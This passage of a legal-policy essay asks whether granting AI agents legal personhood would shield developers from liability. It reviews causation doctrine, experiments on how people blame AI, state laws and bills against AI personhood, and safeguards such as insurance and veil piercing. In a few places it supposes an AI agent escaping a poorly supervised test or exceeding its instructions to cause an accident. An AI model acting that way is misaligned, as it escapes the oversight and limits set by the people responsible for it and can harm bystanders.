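But another person's act does not break the chain of causation if the defendant should have guarded against that act. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), seven young offenders left an island training camp at night, boarded one yacht and damaged another. The owner of the damaged yacht alleged that the officers in charge had gone to bed instead of supervising them. The House of Lords allowed the claim against the government to proceed, although the offenders were legal persons who had acted deliberately. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that escaped from a badly supervised test. Developers know that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, so they would struggle to argue that the escape was an independent event.

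The argument is stronger when the agent does something that nobody could have foreseen, but a negligence claim would probably fail then, so personhood would make little difference. The argument would also hurt the developer's case if the developer is vicariously liable, because blaming the agent's wrongful choice would help to prove that the developer must pay. California has already banned the defence that an AI system caused harm autonomously.

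Ordinary people do not seem to think that an AI system's choice excuses its developer. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants tended to hold the developer causally responsible for a harmful event even when they saw the AI as the main cause. They judged the developer about equally harshly whether it had ignored safety evaluations for profit or had never carried them out. Adding the developer to the story barely changed how much causal responsibility they assigned to the AI, but it reduced how much they assigned to the human user. In a trial, such judgments would help the user and make it harder for the developer to shift blame to its agent.

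### Blaming the machine

Jurors' sympathies can affect a verdict even if the formal rules are clear. But blaming an AI agent shields its developer only if doing so reduces what the developer owes. This could happen if jurors divide fault by percentage, or if they find that the company was not careless because the AI seems more at fault. Strict or vicarious liability largely prevents this, because the company then pays whether or not jurors think it deserves the blame.

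*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested whether people blame an AI system more when it seems to have a mind. In an initial study, 180 participants read stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. Asked to divide responsibility among four parties, they assigned on average about 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI. They also rated how much of a mind the AI seemed to have on a seven-point scale. Each additional point was associated with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 percentage points less for the company.

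Joo then varied the description of the AI in a study with 163 participants. Those who read about an AI with a name, hobbies and a dog blamed it more than the control group did (3.0 versus 2.4 on a seven-point scale), but they did not blame the company less. This time participants rated each party separately, so they could blame the AI more without blaming anyone else less.

In the last experiment, 101 participants again divided 100% of the blame, this time for an AI showing violent videos to a small child. Giving the AI a name and personality raised its share from 5.8% to 10.2% and lowered the company's from 29.5% to 23.2%. These effects are fairly small (0.35 and 0.34 standard deviations) and fragile, because they were statistically significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in one direction.

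The shift would matter even less in a lawsuit if the company, its AI management team and the programmer all belonged to the same business. Participants judged the three separately, but their combined share fell only from 83% to 79%. The effect also appeared only when participants had to divide a fixed total, though many American juries do this too.

People also want to punish AI systems directly. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,559 people in two studies about harm in medicine and war. In the main study, 3,315 Americans rated from 0 to 3 how much the wrongdoer deserved punishment. AI systems and robots averaged 1.42, and humans averaged 2.41. Whether the wrongdoer was an AI system, a robot or a human had a large effect, explaining about 16% of the variation in ratings that remained after accounting for other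 factors. Whether it was supervised or fully autonomous explained only 1% by the same measure.

The same participants doubted that punishment would deter machines, and they opposed letting machines own assets. Support for AI systems and robots holding assets averaged −0.96 on a scale from −2 to 2. Lawmakers who made machines liable but barred them from owning assets would create a defendant that people could blame but that could not pay. However, participants also held manufacturers and others connected with the machine responsible. They generally blamed these parties more when the machine was fully autonomous, although they blamed its human supervisor less.

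The mock-juror experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is closer to a real trial. Its 199 American participants learned a simplified legal test for fault and each judged two accidents. Among the 190 who passed the checks on both cases, 36% assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. One participant assigned 65% of the fault to an AI system that had deleted a business's data and none to the company behind the system, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

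The experimenters then told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the blame again. Much of the AI's share did not go to the company. In 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, participants shifted some of its share to the victim, the user or both. That figure includes participants who scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. On a stricter measure that leaves them out, participants shifted extra blame to the victim or user in 27% of the judgments.

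One participant first put 10% of the fault on the victim and 15% on the AI, but later put 25% on the victim. That would cut the victim's compensation for a $100,000 loss from $90,000 to $75,000. So deployers will not necessarily bear the blame if AI systems are not treated as persons. But personhood could be worse for victims if the agent had no money and nobody else had to pay its share. In that case, the business could not have collected 65% of its damages under the split chosen by the participant who put 65% of the fault on the AI.

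Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between blaming the AI and believing that everyday AI systems have minds. This does not necessarily contradict Joo, who asked about the particular AI in each story, but it suggests that a developer could not rely on giving an agent a human name and personality to win over a jury. In a June 2026 poll that Brakel cites, 77% of registered American voters wanted the law always to treat AI as a tool under human control. Some people evidently prefer that rule in general but still blame the machine when they hear about a particular accident.

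A company may benefit from using a machine even if nobody blames the machine. *Hiding Behind Machines* reports that, after a bad outcome, participants tended to judge people who had delegated the task to a machine more leniently than people who had delegated it to a human. When the outcome was good, those who had delegated to a machine did not lose a comparable amount of credit. This advantage would exist even without AI personhood.

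Prosecutors would find it hard to put an AI system on trial. *‘Hard AI Crime’* argues that some advanced agents could plausibly carry out the physical part of a crime and have something like the required intent. But criminal law generally punishes only those who deserve blame as moral agents, and it is doubtful that an AI system qualifies. Even if it did, convicting the system would protect its developer only if prosecutors treated the conviction as a reason not to pursue the company, since a company can be guilty alongside another offender.

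In practice, the blame may fall on a human operator with little control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

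Elish observed something different from the experiments in which people blamed the AI, but it could help a developer just as much. If the agent at the chemical plant opened the wrong valve, jurors might blame a night-shift worker who had 30 seconds to notice. In a state where each party owes only its own share of the damages, the residents would then have to collect the worker's share from the worker, who could pay almost none of it. This could happen even if the law never made the agent a person.

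## Bans on AI personhood and safeguards against a shield

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws to keep AI systems from becoming legal persons. None of these laws specifies who pays when an AI agent harms someone. That depends on other rules, such as compulsory insurance, which lawmakers could adopt with or without AI personhood.

### Four short laws

| State | Year | Main wording on AI |
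|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | AI "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho" |
| North Dakota | 2023 | The term "person" "does not include" AI |
| Utah | 2024 | Government bodies "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI |
| Tennessee | 2026 | The term "person" does not include AI, software or "any type of machine" |

Idaho's law was the first. Liebman (2026) recounts in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that the original bill denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", which arguably included humans and companies. Within a week its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, introduced a new version that protected both. North Dakota's bill originally listed corporations alongside AI. The final version of the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* only defines the word "person" and prohibits nothing.

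Tennessee's law is also a definition. Such a definition tells judges how to read the word "person" in the state's statutes, so nobody could argue that a law written for people and companies also covers AI agents. Someone could argue that in Colorado, where the general definition includes any "other legal entity". Idaho and Utah go further and forbid granting personhood to AI.

Utah's ban is the most thorough. It binds courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature, though a future legislature could repeal it. The ban's use of the word "recognize" probably means it also covers AI persons created elsewhere. If Nevada made AI agents legal persons and one injured someone in Utah, a Utah court would presumably have to treat the agent as a thing, and the victim would have to sue the people behind it. The statute defines legal personhood as the "rights and obligations" of a person. It doesn't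 make clear whether the ban covers only the full set of rights and obligations or also a single duty, such as a duty to pay for damage.

The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, challenged the Utah law in January 2025. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law vague and unconstitutional. A judge dismissed the case that May without ruling on those claims, finding the dispute unsuitable for the court to resolve.

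Tennessee's bill passed the Senate by 26 votes to 6 and the House by 93 to 2, and became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). LegiList's *SB 837* (2025) records that the original bill also defined "life" and "human being", the latter from fertilisation onwards. The Senate removed both definitions.

### What the sponsors wanted

In Idaho and Utah, the sponsors were mostly worried about personhood for animals and the environment. Nichols told colleagues that the farming industry had raised the issue, and warned of an orangutan with personhood in Florida and of workers' rights for robots in a Texas brothel. Liebman considers such examples apocryphal. Walt Brooks, who sponsored Utah's law, complained that environmentalists were using personhood "as a weapon". He said his bill equated personhood with being human, although companies are also legal persons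 in Utah.

Nichols later said in an email, quoted by Kalantry (2025) in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, that Idaho wanted to protect "individual accountability" as well as human rights. Kalantry thinks both sponsors are wrong to equate legal persons with genetic humans, but still opposes AI personhood because it would protect developers and leave victims to sue an AI system that owns nothing.

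Tennessee's sponsors had AI in mind from the beginning. The state's House Republicans cited chatbots running for office, companies appointing robot chief executives, and teenagers who had killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots. These concerns are serious, especially the suicides, but defining "person" does not make chatbots safer for teenagers.

Other politicians have argued directly against letting people use AI as a shield from liability. Thad Claggett, a Republican in Ohio, believes that only humans are made in the image of God, but he also wants courts to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind" (News From The States). In Kentucky, the Democrat Adrielle Camuel has proposed a law that would bar anyone from using AI as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

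### What a ban leaves open

American judges develop parts of the law themselves, so a judge could in theory recognise an AI system as a person without legislation. Alexander and Caviola think the main effect of the bans is to prevent this, since they change little immediately because AI systems have no rights or duties to lose. Such a ruling seems unlikely. The judges who rejected the claims brought for Happy the elephant and Naruto the macaque wanted legislators to decide, and they would probably be at least as cautious about software.

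A ban also stops a developer from arguing that its agent is a separate person who should pay instead. But it leaves at least three questions open.

A ban on AI personhood does not determine who pays for harm. In Tennessee, the jogger whose leg was broken by the boards may still recover nothing if nobody was careless. A legislature could also protect developers while keeping the ban, by capping their liability in return for payments into a fund, as the European Parliament suggested in 2017.

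It also does not decide whether AI is a product, so the jogger might still have to prove carelessness.

Finally, a company run by AI agents remains a legal person. Linda Halsey, whose work Liebman cites, argues that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the personhood of such companies. The conflict seems manageable, since the company would be the person and the agent its tool. But under that reading, a developer in Idaho could still put its riskiest agents into a subsidiary with $5 million.

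### Broader bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin

Legislators have introduced bills against AI personhood in 12 states since 2022, by Alexander and Caviola's count. Three of the newer ones, in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin, would also have declared that AI systems are not conscious and cannot marry.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Claggett introduced in September 2025, is the most useful example because it includes rules on liability. Under the bill, an AI system could not own property or serve as a company's director or manager, and "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" would be responsible for any harm it caused. Developers and manufacturers would be liable for defects, but not merely because a user had misused the system.

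The jogger might win damages from the furniture maker under this bill. The company employed the AI system in the forklift, so the company would be responsible even if it had been careful. But the bill also provides that failing to supervise an AI system "may constitute negligence", which would be unnecessary if the system's owner always had to pay. A court would have to decide which reading was right.

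The bill might also benefit the developer, because it makes the deployer the first target of a lawsuit and requires proof of a defect or negligence before the developer has to pay. If the deployer is a small workshop and the developer is worth billions, a law against AI personhood could leave the victim seeking compensation from the poorer of the two. A developer that runs its own agent, as at the chemical plant, would not get this protection, because the bill's definition of an owner includes anyone who creates or operates an AI system.

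The bill would also void "any attempt to hold an AI system liable". This prevents developers from using an agent as a liability shield, but it could disadvantage someone injured by an agent with £50,000 in the bank and no known owner. The bill treats the money as belonging to whoever is responsible for the agent. If nobody could find that person, the victim might need a separate procedure to claim against the account.

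Apparently, none of the three bills had become law by early December 2026. The last committee hearing listed on the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page took place in November 2025. A year later, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that legislators were unlikely to pass any AI rules before their December deadline. In September 2026, Alexander and Caviola listed four states with bans, not including Missouri or Wisconsin, and wrote that Wisconsin's AB 959 "would have" barred AI systems from holding rights.

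### The case for waiting

Alexander and Caviola think all these bills are premature. Like Salib and Goldstein, they think an advanced agent with legal personhood might obey the law to avoid losing its money or computing power, and a state with a ban could not find out whether it would. They would prefer research and small trials, with a federal committee studying the question before it becomes urgent.

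They also object to legislators declaring that AI systems are not conscious while scientists still disagree about whether they could be. A wrong declaration could lead to the mistreatment of beings that can suffer, and might be hard to reverse.

They accept that some fears behind the bills are reasonable. A company could create millions of digital "persons" and control an election if they could vote. An agent with property rights might accumulate wealth at everyone else's expense. But they think narrower laws would address these dangers better, such as bans on AI voting, on marriages between humans and AI systems, or on AI access to bank accounts. A ban on bank accounts, however, might leave an agent unable to hold money to compensate its victims.

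The objection about consciousness is persuasive, because Ohio's legislature cannot settle by vote what an AI system experiences, and liability does not depend on the answer. The worry about closing off options seems weaker for short laws like Tennessee's. Legislators could repeal such a law if they wanted to try out AI personhood, and Alexander and Caviola themselves doubt that today's language models should be persons. Ehrett, who lists the protection of AI companies from liability first among the likely effects of personhood, would treat AI as a tool and apply ordinary product liability. A state could do that now and reconsider personhood later.

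### Testing the safeguards on the chemical plant

Suppose a state did make AI agents legal persons. At the chemical plant, a $1 million safety test would cut the risk of a $100 million accident from 2% to 0.5%. If the agent alone were liable and had only $5 million, the developer would skip the test. The table shows the effect of adding one safeguard at a time. The test pays for itself only if the figure in the last column is more than $1 million.

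| Safeguard | Residents collect | Developer saves by testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $75,000 |
| Developer pays whatever the agent cannot | $100 million | $1.5 million |
| Agent must hold $20 million | $20 million | $300,000 |
| Agent must hold $70 million | $70 million | $1.05 million |
| Full insurance, same premium for everyone | $100 million | Nothing |
| Full insurance, premium based on risk | $100 million | $1.5 million |
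| Registration only | $5 million | $75,000 |
| Veil piercing that succeeds 40% of the time | $43 million on average | $645,000 |

The figures are for a developer that can pay $100 million, and they exclude insurers' costs and legal fees. The 40% is the rate Thompson found in reported American cases, used here only as an illustration.

### Keeping the developer liable

The simplest safeguard is a clause stating that the new status does not reduce anyone else's liability, like the New Zealand rule on the Crown's existing liabilities for the Whanganui riverbed. The clause would prevent the agent from replacing a careless developer as the defendant. It would not help the residents if the developer had been careful and could be held liable only for negligence.

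A stronger rule would make the developer pay any damages the agent could not. The agent's lack of money would then no longer protect the developer, and it would matter much less if jurors blamed the agent.

This rule is easy to defend when the developer runs the plant itself, but less so when a customer uses a general model for something the developer never intended and could not monitor. Lawmakers could instead place the liability on whichever company had more control over the risk, as the European Commission's expert group proposed. Either way, the rule's value depends on how much the liable company can pay. A start-up with $2 million would add little to the agent's $5 million.

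### Minimum capital

A minimum capital rule would require the agent, or the company that runs it, to hold a certain amount of money. This deals with agents that cannot pay, but the amount has to be large. A $20 million minimum would quadruple what the residents could collect, but the minimum would have to be about $67 million to make the test worthwhile for the developer.

Setting aside $67 million would cost the developer about $2 million a year if it could earn three percentage points more by investing the money elsewhere. That is more than the $1.5 million of expected harm that the test prevents. Capital requirements therefore make most sense for smaller risks, or as a deposit that covers the first part of a claim.

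A statute would also need to require the agent to keep the minimum amount at all times and let a court recover improper payments. Otherwise, the agent could spend the money on computing power or pay it to the developer as a fee, and the residents might find an empty account after the accident.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance is usually cheaper, because one insurer can cover many plants without setting aside $100 million for each. It also pays when an agent cannot, and full cover would compensate all the residents. But it encourages care only if the premium depends on the risk.

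Suppose every plant pays the same premium. The developer would have no financial reason to run the test, because it would get no discount for testing and the insurer would pay for any accident. With no insurance and only its $5 million fund at stake, it would save $75,000 by testing. Compulsory insurance could therefore make accidents more likely while ensuring that victims were paid. If the insurer instead charged $2 million without the test and $500,000 with it, the developer would run the test.

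Past accidents help car insurers set premiums, but they are a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. If the 2% risk is annual, a plant that skips the test has about an 82% chance of going ten years without an accident, compared with about 95% for one that runs it, so an insurer can learn very little from a clean record. The insurer has to check the precautions directly, for example by auditing the agent's tests and logs.

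AI is also difficult to insure because thousands of customers may use the same model. If one update made every copy open the wrong valve, many plants could have accidents in the same week. Insurers may respond by setting low coverage limits or refusing to cover AI at all. Since January 2026, American insurers have had the option of excluding generative AI from general liability policies with standard wordings from the data company Verisk. If no insurer would cover the plant's agent, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban on using it. A ban might be right for an agent that runs a chemical plant but excessive for one that makes purchases.

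Kalantry doubts that insurance or a bond would be enough, because nobody knows how much harm AI systems can do and the developer will almost certainly have more money than it has set aside for its agent. This is a good reason not to let insurance replace the developer's liability. The residents could claim on the policy and then sue the developer for the rest. Lawmakers should also make the insurer pay the residents even if the developer broke the policy's terms, and let the insurer recover the money from the developer.

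### Registration

Registration makes the other safeguards easier to enforce, although, as the table shows, it does not close any of the four routes by itself. As with A-corp certificates, a registrar could require proof of insurance. A public register could also name the insurer and the responsible company, so the residents would not have to work out whom to sue.

The registrar would have to decide what counts as one agent. If a developer could divide the plant among twenty agents and insure each for $5 million, an accident caused by one of them would leave the residents with the same $5 million as before, much as with Carlton's taxis. Lawmakers could prevent this by basing the required cover on the harm an agent could do, and by making all of the developer's agents at the plant jointly liable for harm that any of them causes.

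### Veil piercing in Missouri and Ohio

The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1462* would let a court make parent companies and "key stakeholders" pay when an AI system caused significant harm. A victim would have to prove one of three things:

- Someone had intentionally given an AI subsidiary too little money in order to avoid paying damages.
- Someone had used a corporate structure to hide or deflect liability.
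- The parent had directly controlled the AI system's development, deployment or risks while using layers of companies to protect itself.

The last ground could reach a developer that made all the important decisions for a subsidiary, which would be a useful addition to the usual American rules. But all three grounds seem to depend on showing what the company intended. A developer with good lawyers would record some ordinary business reason for giving its subsidiary only $5 million. Millon's test of reasonable insurance or cash would be easier for a victim to meet.

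Ohio's bill lists almost the same grounds, but a parent would have "no liability" through veil piercing for violations of the bill unless the victim proved one of them. The list omits mixing a subsidiary's money with the parent's, which can be enough to pierce the veil under ordinary law, so the bill could make it harder to hold the parent company liable.

Kalantry discusses Alicia Lai's proposal to make AI systems legal persons and let victims pierce the veil between an AI system and its developer. Kalantry replies that courts seldom pierce the veil even for companies. At the chemical plant, the developer would run the test only if it expected a court to make it pay in more than about 65% of cases. Veil piercing also comes after years of litigation, so it works better as a remedy for abuse than as the main protection for people living near a plant.

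### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) summarises a model bill that the think tank published in July 2026 for state legislators to adopt. The bill would ban AI personhood and set rules on who pays for harm.

The bill applies to general-purpose models that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train and could cause death, serious injury or disruption to critical infrastructure if left uncontrolled. It places liability on the few companies that train or control such models, not on university researchers or ordinary software firms. This narrow scope makes the bill easier to pass, but a small model could also cause serious harm, for example by opening the wrong valve. Training methods are likely to become more efficient, so a future model might be just as dangerous while staying below the threshold.

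A rule that AI models are products would settle the question that the judge in the *Garcia* case could answer only provisionally. Victims could use a state's existing product liability law without first arguing that software counts as a product. The rule would help the jogger more than the sawmill, because American product liability generally does not cover purely financial losses.

*AI models are not persons.* Under this clause, a developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model "acted on its own" or seemed to have intentions. California already bars the first argument. The clause would stop a developer from claiming that its agent's free choice broke the chain of causation. The developer could presumably still blame a different cause, such as a faulty valve.

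*Contracts cannot move the developer's liability to others.* Suppose the developer's standard terms require the furniture maker to reimburse it for any claim. The jogger could still sue the developer, but the furniture maker might go bankrupt reimbursing it. The model bill would void such terms. This mainly protects small businesses, but it also gives the developer a stronger reason to make its AI model safe, because it could no longer pass on the cost of claims.

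The developer is the manufacturer, and would lose this status only if someone else altered the model both substantially and unforeseeably. Developers expect customers to fine-tune their models, so ordinary fine-tuning would probably not remove that status. The case might be harder if someone stole a model and removed its safeguards.

*Liability is joint and several.* The rule would cover developers, distributors and deployers. Because the model could not have a share, jurors could not assign 15% of the damages to a defendant with no money. They might still blame the victim, as some participants did in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

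Courts get a list of factors for deciding whether a model is defective, including ways for humans to control the model, security measures and thorough testing before release. In the chemical plant example, the residents could point to the $1 million test that the developer skipped. But they would still have to prove a defect, and they might get no compensation if the developer had run every sensible test and the agent opened the valve anyway.

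The institute's summary lists no insurance or minimum capital requirement. Most companies that can afford to train such a large model could pay for a $100 million accident, but they might not be able to pay for one that disrupted a national power grid. A developer could still avoid liability by moving a model into a poorer subsidiary, unless courts treated the parent as one of the companies "controlling" the model.
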